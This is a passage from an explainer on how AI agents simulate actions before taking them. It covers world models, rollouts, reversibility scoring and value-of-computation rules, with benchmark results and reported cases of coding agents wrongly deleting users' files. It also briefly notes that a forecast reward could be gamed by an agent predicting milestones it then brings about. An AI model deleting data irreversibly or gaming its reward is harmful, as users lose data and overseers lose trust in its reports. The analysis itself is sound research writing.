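# Simulation before action in AI agents: rollouts, scenario weights and brittleness checks

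## What it means for an agent to simulate before acting

Simulation before action means that an AI agent predicts what an action would lead to, and tests the assumptions behind its plan, before it changes anything in the world. An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions. In most current agents, a large language model (LLM) reads a web page, a file or the output of a command and chooses the next click, edit or command. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes many of these agents as still "largely reactive". A reactive agent goes straight from what it has just seen to its next action. An agent that simulates makes a prediction in between, though designs differ a good deal in what they predict and how they use the prediction.

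### An agent with a full disk

Suppose an agent has to free space on a server whose disk is almost full. It finds a large directory named `backup-old` that nobody has modified for months, and believes it is an unused backup. The agent could delete the directory now, or move it to a quarantine area on a second disk and delete it after a week only if nothing has gone wrong. Quarantine also frees the space, but the move takes longer and fills up the second disk in the meantime. Deleting the directory now is better if the agent's belief is true, but if some program still reads those files, they will be lost.

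Agents do make this mistake. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) warns that an instruction as simple as "clean the folder" can hide a command that loses data. Tom's Hardware reported the closest real case to the example in *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* (2026). A developer had asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to back up a system. The agent was using a Unix-style shell on Windows, where paths are written differently from standard Windows paths. It mistook the live user folder for a backup it had misplaced and deleted the developer's whole profile.

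OpenAI's GPT-5.6 made a related error in July 2026. According to Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the model tried to set up a temporary directory by redefining the variable that holds the location of the user's home directory, then deleted the real home directory. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* covers a developer's claim, made in September, that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, this happened because the agent treated junctions, which are pointers to folders stored elsewhere, as ordinary folders and followed them into live files.

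These cases are weak evidence of how often agents delete the wrong thing. Two of them rest on a single Reddit post each, and OpenAI counted only "a handful" of deletions, as The Decoder reported in *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. In each case, the delete command worked as designed, but the agent was wrong about what it was deleting. This is a problem for any design that relies on prediction, because a simulation that starts from the same false belief will predict the intended result.

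### One pass through the loop

The agent starts from a belief state, which is what it currently believes about the world, ideally expressed as probabilities over possible states. For the directory, the agent might believe that it is very likely an unused backup but possibly the input to a report that runs every night. If the agent records only "unused backup" in its notes, it loses the second possibility, and later steps in the loop will not recover it unless one of them checks for it.

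Next, the agent proposes candidate actions, such as deletion, quarantine or a read-only probe. A read-only probe gathers information without changing anything, for example by listing the programs that have files open in the directory.

The agent then runs a rollout for each candidate action using a world model, which is anything that predicts the next state or observation from the current one and an action. If the directory is unused, the rollout for deletion might show that the disk has room and nothing fails overnight. If the nightly report needs the directory, the report fails and the files can't be restored. Under quarantine the report also fails, but somebody can move the directory back in the morning.

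Each candidate has more than one imagined future, so the agent has to decide how much weight to give each one. It might weight them by probability or give extra weight to the bad cases. It also looks for assumptions that would make the plan fail if they were false. Deleting the directory is safe only if the directory is what its name suggests, no link leads out of it into live files, and nobody needs the contents. Under the quarantine plan, a job that runs once a month may not run during the week, so a week without errors wouldn't prove that the directory is unused.

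The agent then acts, revises the plan or asks a person. If it quarantines the directory, it reads the logs the next morning. If the nightly report has failed, it should believe that the directory is in use and put it back. A week without trouble strengthens the belief that the directory is unused, though that belief can become outdated if a colleague starts a new job that needs the old files.

Few real systems have every part of this. WebDreamer, a web agent from *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), predicts an outcome for each candidate action and picks among the predictions. The basic planner of this type has no separate step that searches for false assumptions. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) describe a guardrail that looks for a way to undo a proposed action and can block the action if it finds none, but the version they tested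 never simulates the full state that the action would produce.

### Terms and notation

Simulation before action builds on a standard picture of an agent and a world in a loop, formally called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Reinforcement learning textbooks have drawn this loop for decades. *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (World Labs, 2026) describes it plainly. The agent's actions affect the state of the world, which the agent never sees directly, and the agent receives observations that inform its next action. World Labs builds models of three-dimensional space, but the loop applies equally well to an agent working on a file server.

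| Term | Notation | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| State | sₜ | Everything true of the server at step t, including which programs depend on the directory |
| Observation | oₜ | What the agent gets to see, such as a listing with names, sizes and dates |
| Action | aₜ | List, move or delete the directory |
| Policy | aₜ ~ π(· ∣ hₜ, g) | The rule that turns the goal g and the history hₜ of past observations and actions into the next action |
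| Partial observability | bₜ(s) = P(sₜ = s ∣ hₜ) | Several states fit the same listing, so the agent can at best hold a probability for each; bₜ is its belief state |
| World model | ŝₜ₊₁ = M(sₜ, aₜ) | The predicted server after one command; the hat marks a prediction |
| Rollout | τ = (aₜ, ŝₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁, …, ŝₜ₊ₖ) | Delete, then the predicted disk, then the next action, and so on |
| Horizon | k | How many steps ahead the rollout goes |

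The formula for the world model follows Li and colleagues, who define it over the state as the agent sees it because the agent cannot access the true state. The model M can be an LLM prompted to predict the result of a command, a network trained on recorded transitions, or a program. It can return the entire next state or only the change. For a deletion, a description of the change ("`backup-old` is gone, the disk has more free space") is far shorter than a listing of every file on the server.

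To choose among m candidates, the agent produces a rollout τᵢ for each, a scorer V rates the rollouts, and the agent executes the first action of the highest-rated one, i* = arg maxᵢ V(τᵢ). *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) formalizes a one-step version in which an LLM rates each candidate from 1 to 9 and the planner uses the expected rating. Often the same LLM writes the prediction and scores it. Chen and Chen tested this arrangement in a text-based household game and found that the predictions mostly restated what the agent already believed. If that holds more widely, simulating the deletion of `backup-old` will not usually reveal that the agent is wrong about it.

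### Steps that cannot be undone

For many problems, trying an action and seeing what happens works better than predicting the result. A search algorithm takes a branch, checks where it leads, and goes back if the result is poor. But going back can take a lot of work on the web. In *WebOperator* (2025), a search method for web agents, the agent finds the last page state that its current path shares with the path to its target state, undoes every action back to that point, and replays the actions that lead to the target. An older method resets the site to its starting state and replays everything. Because undoing actions on a live page is unreliable, WebOperator first rehearses the return in a parallel browser tab.

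*Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025), a survey, lists backtracking in depth-first search, best-first search and Monte Carlo tree search as methods that assume an agent can return to an earlier state. It gives sending an email, executing a trade and giving a patient medication as counterexamples. *R-WoM* (2025), a world-model method for agents that operate computers, and WebDreamer, by Gu and colleagues, both start from the same problem. Inside a world model, the search algorithms work again because the agent can discard a predicted state and return to the previous one using only computation. However, the predictions it searches through may be wrong.

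*Designing for Doubt* (2026) contrasts agents with chatbots. A user can notice and discard a chatbot's bad advice, but an agent's mistake may change the world in a way that nobody can undo. According to the paper, an early irreversible step also limits every later correction. If the agent deletes `backup-old` in its second step and discovers the nightly report in its fifth, it can no longer recover the files.

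How irreversible is a given action? Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort actions into four classes:

- Idempotent actions, in their usage, leave the world as it was. Reading a file is one.
- Reversible actions have an exact inverse. An agent that creates a file can delete it again.
- Compensable actions have no exact inverse, but some repair leaves things acceptable, as when a traveler cancels a ticket and pays a fee.
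- Irreversible actions have no repair, or only one at a prohibitive cost. Deleting unique data without a backup is among their examples.

Moving the files to quarantine is reversible as long as they stay on the second disk. Deleting the directory is reversible only if another copy exists, and the agent has not checked whether one does. A fixed list of dangerous commands therefore cannot determine whether the deletion is reversible.

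Kang and colleagues allow for such cases. In classical planning, an action is reversible if some later sequence of actions restores the earlier state. They turn this definition into a score φ between 0 and 1. Some actions count as reversible only if a stated condition holds in the current state, and compensable actions lose part of their score. A recovery sequence π (here a sequence of actions, not a policy) gets the score of its weakest step, φ(π) = min φ(u) over its steps u, so a single irreversible step brings the sequence's score to zero.

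Zhai and colleagues also propose a measure for a whole task, the reversibility ratio, which is the share of the available tools that are idempotent or reversible. An agent that can list, read, move and permanently delete files scores 3/4. The ratio is a reasonable guide to how easily the agent can adapt when a user changes the request midway, but a poor guide to the danger in this example, which comes entirely from permanent deletion. The minimum score reflects that danger better. However, an agent that refused every step with a score of zero could never delete irreplaceable data, even when the owner wants it gone.

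Zhai and colleagues prove, more or less directly from their definitions, that once an agent has taken an irreversible action that conflicts with what the user wants, no algorithm can fully satisfy the user. They propose changing the tools and the workflow, either by adding ways to undo actions or by postponing irreversible steps. Quarantine, for example, postpones the deletion by a week, which allows time for more evidence to come in. Simulation is meant to help the agent see, before it commits, that such a delay might be worthwhile.

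### Where the idea comes from

The Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that a mind carries a "small-scale model" of reality and tries out alternatives on it. He compared this to engineering, where the designers of the liner *Queen Mary* tested a model in a tank, and nobody would choose between bridge designs by building each one and sending a train over it. One form the idea took in machine learning is Dyna, which Sutton (1990) summarized in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*. A Dyna agent learns a model of its world while it acts, and one process works alternately on the real world and on the model. In a navigation task, Sutton's agent learned by trial and error and planned routes in its model at the same time. Dyna is an ancestor of the agents described here, but it lacks their defining step, which is planning between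 perception and action. *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* describes its execution as "fully reactive". The agent improves its policy by practicing in its model, and when it acts, it just follows that policy. Chen and Chen trace the use of language models as world models to RAP, a 2023 system that searches over an LLM's own predictions.

By now "world model" means several things, and World Labs sorts them by what they output. A renderer outputs observations, in the form of pixels for human eyes. A simulator outputs state, with geometry and physics that hold up when a person or a program inspects them. A planner outputs actions. World Labs sells a product of the second type and argues that simulators matter most, so its ranking deserves some caution, but the division itself is useful. (What it calls a planner is closer to a policy than to a world model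 in the sense of the table above.)

The difference between predicting observations and predicting state also matters in text environments, as in the full-disk example. The usual Unix command for deleting a directory prints nothing when it succeeds, so a world model that predicts only the next terminal output will correctly predict empty output whether the directory was an abandoned backup or the only copy of live data. To tell the two cases apart, the model has to predict which programs have lost their files, or the rollout has to continue until the nightly report runs.

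## Producing rollouts and choosing among them

The simplest way to give an LLM agent a world model is to ask the LLM what an action would do. WebDreamer does this for web pages, and most later designs keep its loop and replace one or two parts. Nearly all of them reportedly complete more tasks than a reactive agent. It is harder to show that the predictions cause the improvement, because an agent that simulates also samples several actions, describes each one and compares them, and any of these steps could help even if the predictions were wrong.

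### WebDreamer, one decision at a time

Gu and colleagues illustrate the loop with a shopping task in which the agent has to find a store's "Data Storage" category and buy the cheapest 512 GB disk. The agent first gives GPT-4o the task, the previous action and a screenshot of the page, and samples several possible next actions. A second call to the model removes candidates that look irrelevant, since at some steps only one or two actions make sense. In the example, the three candidates are clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics" and typing "Disk" into the search box.

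For each candidate action, the model writes a short description of what would change on the page. For example, it predicts that a click on "Electronics" will bring up three subcategories, including "Computers & Accessories". To look further ahead, the model imagines a next action on the predicted page and describes its effect. Gu and colleagues got their best results by simulating a single step, because errors grow as the rollout gets longer.

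The scorer is one more prompt. It asks whether the simulated steps complete the task and, if they don't, whether they are on the right track. The answers become numbers: 1 for complete, 0.5 for on track and 0 for wrong. The agent simulates and rates each candidate n times and takes the average:

V(aᵢ) = (1/n) Σⱼ rᵢⱼ, with each rating rᵢⱼ ∈ {0, 0.5, 1}

"Electronics" has the highest score, 0.8, so the agent clicks it. The agent then looks at the real page and starts again with new candidates, a scheme that control engineers call model predictive control. The scorer's prompt includes a warning that the predicted changes may not match the real website.

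If the agent with the full disk used this scorer, the rollout for deleting `backup-old` would earn a 1, because it shows a disk with free space and so completes the task. Listing the programs that have files open in the directory would earn 0.5 at best, because it frees no space. The scale measures progress and has no value for damage, so losing live data would get the same 0 as a useless click, and only if the model predicted the loss.

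With GPT-4o, WebDreamer raised success on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, from 26.0% to 37.0%. Gu and colleagues ran 100 tasks and scored them with an automatic judge that agrees with human graders 85% of the time. On VisualWebArena, which runs on its own copies of websites, success rose from 17.6% to 23.6%. A tree search that tries actions for real and resets the site to go back reached 26.2% there, but it took an average of 749 to 972 seconds per task, depending on the site, compared with 179 to 234 for WebDreamer and 68 to 88 for the reactive agent. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these results are weak evidence of how much simulation would help a current agent.

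To test whether WebDreamer's gain came only from comparing several candidate actions, Gu and colleagues removed the simulation and had the scorer rate the actions without predicted outcomes. On VisualWebArena's shopping tasks, the reactive agent succeeded 21.1% of the time, the agent that rated actions without simulation 22.8%, and the full WebDreamer 29.8%. They concluded that simulation plays a crucial role. However, removing the simulation also removed the only text that explained what each candidate would mean for the task, so this test can't separate the value of a correct prediction from the value of a helpful description. Some predictions were wrong. In one failed task, the model predicted that scrolling down would show more printers, but only the page footer was left.

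### What later agents predict and how they choose

WMA, a web agent that Chae and colleagues published in 2025, replaces the prompted world model with one they trained for the purpose. An action often changes only a small part of a page, so the trained model describes only the change, in words. A value function then scores the predicted result. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) reports that WMA's developers found that scoring the predicted next state works better than scoring the action alone. Chen and Chen point to two other findings from the WMA work. An agent that uses a prompted LLM as its world model can do worse than one that doesn't simulate, but the agent's choices improved a great deal once it could read what each action really led to. The scorer could evidently use good predictions, which the prompted model did not supply.

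*SIMURA* (Deng, Hou et al., 2025) changed the state from which the predictions start. In its agent, SimuRA (later SiRA), an LLM first summarizes the page in words. This summary and a selective memory of earlier summaries and actions form the agent's belief state. The agent then samples 20 possible actions in plain language, such as "select the 'Cheapest' tab", merges duplicates, and predicts the next summary after each action. After it chooses an action, a separate component translates the choice into a command, such as a click on element 128.

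When an agent plans in words, the summary leaves out advertisements and layout details that could mislead the planner. One planned action can also cover several clicks, so there are fewer steps at which a prediction can go wrong. However, a summary can omit a detail that matters, such as the fact that a program read a file in `backup-old` last night.

SimuRA's best-known result is a rise from 0% to 32.2% on 90 flight-search questions. Much of that rise has nothing to do with simulation. The comparison agent scored zero mainly because 93.3% of its runs ended in action errors, and SimuRA with its simulation switched off already reached 14.4%. The remaining 17.8 points combine two changes, because turning simulation on also lets the agent choose from 20 sampled actions instead of taking the first. No baseline samples many actions and ranks them without predictions, so the results can't separate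 the effect of choosing from the effect of predicting. On 100 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, the difference was smaller, with scores of 19.0% without simulation and 23.0% with it. Deng and colleagues ran nearly all of these tests in late 2024. On questions that span several websites, they noticed that the simulating agent did worse with newer versions of GPT-4o.

Both WebDreamer and SimuRA execute the best candidate even if every candidate is bad. *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds a way to reject them all. In its agent, WAC, a judge model gives each predicted outcome a confidence of 0, 0.5 or 1 and a written reason. If no candidate reaches a set threshold, WAC sends the reasons back to the model that proposes actions, which then tries again. After a fixed number of rounds, WAC executes the highest-scoring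 candidate anyway, so it can still take a bad action that scored low. WAC also uses the world model before any action is proposed, to suggest a next step when the agent seems unsure what to do.

WAC beat WebDreamer by 1.8 points on VisualWebArena (24.5% against 22.7%) and by 1.3 points on Online-Mind2Web (16.0% against 14.7%). Each gap amounts to about four tasks. To test which parts of the design helped, Shen and colleagues added them one at a time on a set of 56 tasks, and each addition let the agent solve one more task. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

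WebDreamer's benefit seems to depend heavily on the underlying model. In their rerun, it only tied with the reactive agent on VisualWebArena when using Qwen3-VL-Plus. With GLM-4.5V, it raised success from 21.4% to 33.9% on the set of 56 tasks.

### Knowledge from outside the agent

A prompted LLM can predict only from what it learned in training and what it has observed during the task. Several designs are meant to give the world model more information.

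Gu and colleagues trained their own world model, Dreamer-7B. They had a program click, type and hover on random websites, and a large vision model described what changed between the screenshots before and after each action. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 3.1 million of these descriptions. As WebDreamer's world model, it scored 35.0% on Online-Mind2Web, compared with 31.0% for the same model before this training and 37.0% for GPT-4o. Its predictions are also terser than GPT-4o's. For a click on "Dosage" on a page about a drug, GPT-4o added guesses about the page's address and advertisements, while Dreamer-7B predicted only dosage information.

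*R-WoM* supplies an LLM with documentation without changing the model. The system searches a collection of software tutorials, ranks the results by relevance, and adds the best passages to the prompts used for prediction and scoring. Its developers first tested what three LLMs knew about how software behaves. The models correctly chose which of two observations would follow an action 77% to 86% of the time, but when they wrote out a whole procedure, only 50% to 65% of their plans agreed with the tutorial. With retrieved tutorials in the prompt, 85% to 95% agreed, though this test had just 40 samples.

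R-WoM also ranks the rollouts against one another instead of scoring each on a three-grade scale, which produces ties when every rollout looks plausible.

With Claude 3.7 Sonnet on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, R-WoM reached 38.5% and WebDreamer 31.2%. Those were tasks for which tutorials existed. For the others, the developers generated tutorials from recorded agent runs and tested newer models as well:

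| OSWorld tasks without ready-made tutorials, success in % | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 4 Sonnet | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No simulation, no tutorials | 32.3 | 35.8 | 45.8 |
| Tutorials only | 33.4 | 36.9 | 46.1 |
| Simulation only (WebDreamer) | 30.9 | 34.4 | 46.4 |
| Simulation with tutorials (R-WoM) | 35.7 | 39.3 | 49.3 |

Simulation alone lowered success slightly for two of the models and barely raised it for the third. Tutorials alone added about a point or less. Combining them did better than either alone by roughly two to five points. This suggests a rollout is more useful when it contains something the agent didn't already know. For `backup-old`, the useful document would be the team's own notes on which jobs read which directories, because an agent with only a general manual for the delete command would predict the deletion correctly but miss the danger.

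In *Mind-Studio* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), an LLM writes the world model as a program. The LLM gets recorded transitions from an Atari game and a file describing the objects, controls and layout. Most transitions only show a character walking, so the system favors those with less common events, such as a collision or an enemy appearing. It strips them down to what changed, and the LLM turns them into a Python simulator. The version that best predicts transitions the LLM has not seen becomes the world model. A person can read the program and check its rules, but it is deterministic, so it cannot represent an enemy that moves at random.

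In the maze game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the program predicted the player's exact position after the chosen action 48.7% of the time. PoE-World, an earlier method that combines many small programs, was right 0.3% of the time. Yet when Qwen3-Coder chose the actions, it reached five of the game's eight subgoals with either world model. It also reached five with an LLM that predicted positions in plain text and was right about 2% of the time. Qwen3-Coder got no further even with previews from the real game, so its choice of actions was the limit in this case. Claude 4 Sonnet reached all eight subgoals with real previews and five with each of the learned models, so better predictions could still help a better planner.

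Across all games and planners, Dong and colleagues made 56 comparisons in which one source of predictions was more accurate than another. The more accurate source led to a better result in 16 of them, the same result in 28 and a worse result in 12. They take this as evidence that accuracy is a useful proxy for success, but the evidence is weak because better results only slightly outnumbered worse ones.

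The largest effort to train a general simulator is *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team. The team collected more than 10 million recorded interactions from seven domains, including terminals, web browsers, Android phones and software engineering. They trained the model in three stages:

1. Continued pretraining on recorded interactions teaches the model how the environments behave.
2. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to reason at length before it predicts.
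3. Reinforcement learning rewards predictions that score well on a rubric and pass a set of fixed rules.

The finished model can simulate a terminal. It reads the session so far and the next command, then writes the output. An operator can also specify what should go wrong. One of the team's example prompts describes a machine with 2 GB of free disk space, on which a large Python package downloads completely and then fails to unpack.

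The team uses the simulator more to train agents than to vet single actions. Agents practice inside it, and trainers can create failures there that rarely occur on real machines. The team found that this practice improved agents more than training in real environments alone did. The simulator would be a weak check on deletions, because it predicts terminal output and a successful deletion prints nothing.

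### Training an agent to write its own forecasts

All these agents have a separate step in which one component predicts and another chooses. *Internalizing the Future* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead puts the forecast into the agent's own output. Before each action, the agent writes an imagined course of events, keywords for the milestones it expects, an analysis of what is still missing, and a percentage for the chance that the plan will succeed. The percentage is a written version of an action value, the reinforcement learning term for an estimate of how well things will go after a given action.

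Zhang and colleagues first tried to teach this by fine-tuning a model on examples in the right format, then applying reinforcement learning. The agent learned to write plausible forecasts, but their content was often badly grounded or misleading, a problem they call the format-capability gap. They attribute it to fine-tuning and reinforcement learning being good at drawing out abilities a model already has but poor at adding new ones.

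They therefore begin earlier, with a large collection of recorded agent runs. At random steps in each run, they insert a summary of what actually happened next and an estimate of the chance of success. The model learns to write these insertions from the preceding history alone, which trains it to forecast real outcomes. Another LLM supplies the success estimates, since measuring each one by replaying the task dozens of times would take too much compute. They then use a smaller set of examples to teach the model the format, and finish with reinforcement learning.

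In that last stage, the agent earns a reward if its keywords turn up later in the run, and another if its percentage fits the result. Let q be the stated probability of success, and let I be 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails. The second reward is

R = I − (q − I)²

An agent that states 90% and fails gets −0.81, while one that states 20% and fails gets −0.04. If the true chance of success is p and the agent states q, the expected reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². Its derivative with respect to q is 2(p − q), so the agent maximizes its expected reward by stating exactly p. Accurate percentages are especially important because the reward for the agent's actions includes its stated confidence, so an overconfident agent would be rewarded for poor steps.

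On search and mathematics tasks, a model with 2 billion parameters did better with this method than with the other training methods Zhang and colleagues tried. Those tasks involve nothing like deleting a directory, where gaps in the rewards would matter. The agent controls the run, so it can earn the keyword reward by forecasting milestones it is about to bring about anyway. The percentage is also only as good as the outcome the trainer grades. If a training run ends as soon as the disk has free space, deletion counts as a success even though the nightly report fails hours later, and the agent learns to state a high probability of success for it.

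*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* describes two other methods, which train for prediction without requiring a success estimate. Before an agent trains on the task itself, RWML rewards it for predicting states that resemble the true next state. In CoMAP, the agent drafts an action, reads a prediction from a separately trained copy of the same model, and revises the draft.

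### Whether the prediction does the work

Chen and Chen tested the assumption behind WebDreamer with something close to a placebo trial. They kept a WebDreamer-style planner fixed and changed only the note that the scorer reads beside each candidate. They used ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent finds household objects, cleans, heats or cools some of them, and puts them where they belong. The game has formal rules, so the researchers can identify the best action by using a conventional planning program to compute the shortest solution from any position.

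The experiment used 1,590 decisions with four candidate actions each: the planning program's choice, two other possible actions, and one that could not work at that moment, such as taking an object from a shelf that the agent has already left. A random guess would be right about 26% of the time. Three open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B) each wrote the simulations and scored them. The table gives the percentage of decisions in which the scorer picked a best action.

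| Note beside each candidate | Llama-8B | Qwen-27B | Gemma-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| Neutral filler text, as long as the simulation | 66.5 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| Purpose of the action, with no prediction | 69.6 | 86.4 | 87.0 |
| The model's own simulation | 66.5 | 85.2 | 85.3 |
| The model's simulation of a different candidate | 62.5 | 78.2 | 77.0 |
| True observation with success and failure swapped | 57.9 | 77.8 | 75.5 |
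| True observation with newly visible objects hidden | 74.8 | 88.0 | 87.8 |
| True observation | 78.7 | 93.8 | 93.3 |

True observations raised accuracy by 8.1 to 11.0 points. The models' own simulations changed it by −1.2 to +0.1 points, about as much as filler text did. Misleading notes lowered accuracy by between 5 and 10 points, so the scorers were using the notes they read.

Simulation can make an agent's choice worse, as one decision by Llama-8B shows. The agent is at a garbage can and has just seen the CD it needs there. Without notes, it correctly rates taking the CD highest, at 7.34 out of 9. Another candidate action is going to the garbage can, where the agent already is. The game would return "Nothing happens", but the simulation predicts that the agent will arrive and see the CD. This raises the useless move's rating from 6.82 to 7.47, making it the highest-rated action.

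These errors concern what Chen and Chen call executability, or whether an action takes effect at all. It was the part of a simulation that best predicted a correct choice. Llama-8B described 86% of the impossible actions as successful. The two larger models did so for only about a quarter of them, but their better predictions didn't improve their choices because they already avoided such actions. Even without any notes, they chose an impossible action in fewer than 4% of decisions. Their simulations caught the failure in more than 80% of the cases where the scorer had already ranked the impossible action last, but in only 62% of the cases where it had not.

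Information from outside the model could help. When the researchers corrected only what each simulation said about whether the action could be executed, accuracy rose by 5.2 points for Llama-8B and by about 2 for the others. Simulations written by Qwen-27B raised Llama-8B's accuracy by 5.0 points, while Llama-8B's simulations lowered the accuracy of both larger models. When told to check an action's preconditions before simulating it, the models described far fewer impossible actions as successful, but only Qwen-27B chose better, by 1.3 points.

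The results are different over whole games. Chen and Chen ran 134 games in which the agent proposed its own candidate actions. Qwen-27B completed 81.3% of them when it rated the actions alone and 90.3% when it also read its own simulations. With true observations in place of simulations, it completed 88.8%, so the simulations did as well as perfect one-step foresight. However, they were not accurate. When the agent went somewhere new because a simulation had placed its target there, the target was missing about two thirds of the time.

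Qwen-27B won 87.3% of games with notes that only recalled what the agent had last seen at each destination and made no predictions. This was a gain of eight games, compared with twelve for simulation. Notes that stated only the purpose of each action reached 86.6%. Success fell to 76.1% when the researchers shuffled the simulations among the candidate actions, so the text did have to match its action.

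Chen and Chen conclude that self-simulation mainly restates what the agent already knows when it has to choose. An action such as "go to shelf 4" does not mention that shelf 4 was empty, so the scorer has to find that fact in a long history. A simulation puts that fact next to the action. In one game, Qwen-27B without simulations searched twelve shelves in order, tried two cabinets and a safe, and then searched the same twelve shelves again. With simulations, it found the watch in a drawer and finished in 16 steps. It had imagined watches in several places, but only one of those places held a watch, and the agent never went there.

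This explanation would also account for the difference between the two experiments, because half of the single decisions came within the first three steps of a game, when there was little history to lose track of. But the experiments differ in other ways, including where the candidates came from, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

Gemma-31B gained nothing from the whole procedure of proposing, simulating and scoring actions. The reactive version of the agent, which took its first choice, had a success rate of 77.6%. Ranking bare actions lowered this to 70.9%, and adding the model's own simulations raised it to 76.9%. The recalled notes added only 1.5 points, too little to distinguish from chance, so the finding that recall recovers two thirds of the gain rests on one model and one run of each game.

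Chen and Chen studied one-step lookahead in a single deterministic text game, with open models of 8 to 31 billion parameters. They did not test trained world models, and they suggest examining web agents and longer rollouts next. Their study offers another explanation for WebDreamer's results but doesn't refute them. Removing the simulation altogether could not have ruled out this explanation. The study also fits the OSWorld figures from R-WoM, where simulation helped the newer models mainly when it came with tutorials.

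If the agent saw the schedule for the nightly report earlier in the session, a self-simulation might restate it when the agent considers deleting `backup-old`. If the agent never opened the schedule, the simulation can't supply the missing fact. Correctly predicting whether the delete command will execute doesn't help either, since the command will work. In ALFWorld, when the best action was to look somewhere new, true observations raised accuracy by 18 to 21 points and self-simulations by 2 at most. The agent can't observe the true result of a deletion in advance, but it can run a read-only probe first.

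## Deciding when to simulate and how far ahead

An agent that can simulate has to decide whether a step is worth simulating, how many candidate actions to try and how many steps ahead to look. For `backup-old`, a rollout could cover the next minute, the coming night or the next month. WebDreamer and most of its successors run the same procedure at every step. Metareasoning, the study of how to choose what to compute, provides a rule for deciding case by case.

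### The value of one more rollout

An agent should keep simulating only while the expected improvement in its choice is worth more than the computation it requires. Matheson and the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed this idea in 1968, according to Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) in *Selecting Computations*. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, built it into a program for the board game Othello. The program clearly beat a standard search that used the same evaluation function, while examining far fewer positions.

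Let mₐ be the expected value of action a given what the agent knows now, and m′ₐ its expected value after some computation c. The one-step form of the rule, which Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, derives for agents that care only about the quality of their final choice, gives c the value

VOC(c) = E[maxₐ m′ₐ] − maxₐ mₐ − cost(c)

In *Learning to select computations* (2017), the agent stops computing and acts once no computation has a positive value of computation (VOC).

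Some made-up numbers show how this works for the full disk:

| | Directory is unused | Directory is in use |
|---|---|---|
| Delete now | 10 | −100 |
| Quarantine | 8 | 0 |

If the agent estimates a 5% chance that something uses the directory, deleting it has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 and quarantining it has an expected value of 0.95 × 8 = 7.6, so the agent chooses quarantine. A check that showed for certain whether anything uses the directory would let the agent delete it in the 95% of cases where that is safe, for an expected value of 9.5. The check therefore adds 1.9, and the agent should run it if doing so lowers the expected value by less than that. A rollout adds no value if its result couldn't change the agent's choice, even if the rollout is very detailed.

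The most informative computation does not always improve an agent's choice. Tuisov proves that an agent which always picks the most informative computation can end up with an arbitrarily small fraction of the available value. For example, an agent could learn the exact size of every file in `backup-old` and still have no evidence about whether a nightly job reads them.

Simulated failures also do no real damage. Hay and colleagues point out that the bandit algorithms behind many game-playing programs were designed for trials with real consequences, such as a gambler paying for each pull of a slot machine. These algorithms avoid options that look bad, and they have no rule for when to stop. Simulating the deletion of live data does no more harm than simulating its move to quarantine, so an agent can look closely at the outcomes it most wants to avoid.

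### Why the agent can only estimate it

Computing the exact value of a rollout means considering every result it might have, every further rollout the agent might then run, and so on. Tuisov notes that this is generally as hard as the original search problem. The one-step formula is easier to compute because it assumes that the agent will act right after the next computation, but this assumption makes the agent stop too early. One rollout may only give the agent a suspicion about the nightly report, and it may need a second rollout to reverse its decision. Each rollout looks worthless when the agent considers it alone. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the one-step formula favors another computation, the full calculation does too, so the formula never makes the agent continue when it should stop.

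Hay and colleagues also prove that the best policy runs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of each computation. If a rollout costs 0.1 in the example, the average is at most 19. A single decision can take more, and they construct a case in which the evidence keeps canceling out and the best policy continues computing after the total cost of its computations exceeds what the decision was worth.

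A more serious difficulty for an LLM agent is that it has to estimate the value of a check from the same beliefs the check is supposed to test. Suppose the agent is overconfident and puts the chance that the directory is in use at 0.1%. It then expects 9.89 from deleting immediately and 9.99 from acting with perfect information, so a check seems to be worth only 0.1, and the agent may well delete without checking. If the real chance is 5%, the check would have raised its expected result from 4.5 to 9.5.

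### Errors add up along a rollout

If each predicted step is correct with probability p, and errors are independent, then all k steps of a rollout are correct with probability pᵏ. With p = 0.95, a five-step rollout is entirely correct 77% of the time, a ten-step rollout 60% and a twenty-step rollout 36%. With p = 0.99, a ten-step rollout is entirely correct 90% of the time.

Real errors are rarely independent. A wrong prediction can leave the model in a state it has never encountered, which makes the next prediction worse. Ten predictions that all assume nobody uses `backup-old` will tend to be right or wrong together. A rollout can also support the right choice even if some of its details are wrong. The formula is therefore best read as a warning about long rollouts in which every step depends on the one before.

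### The best-looking plan is probably overrated

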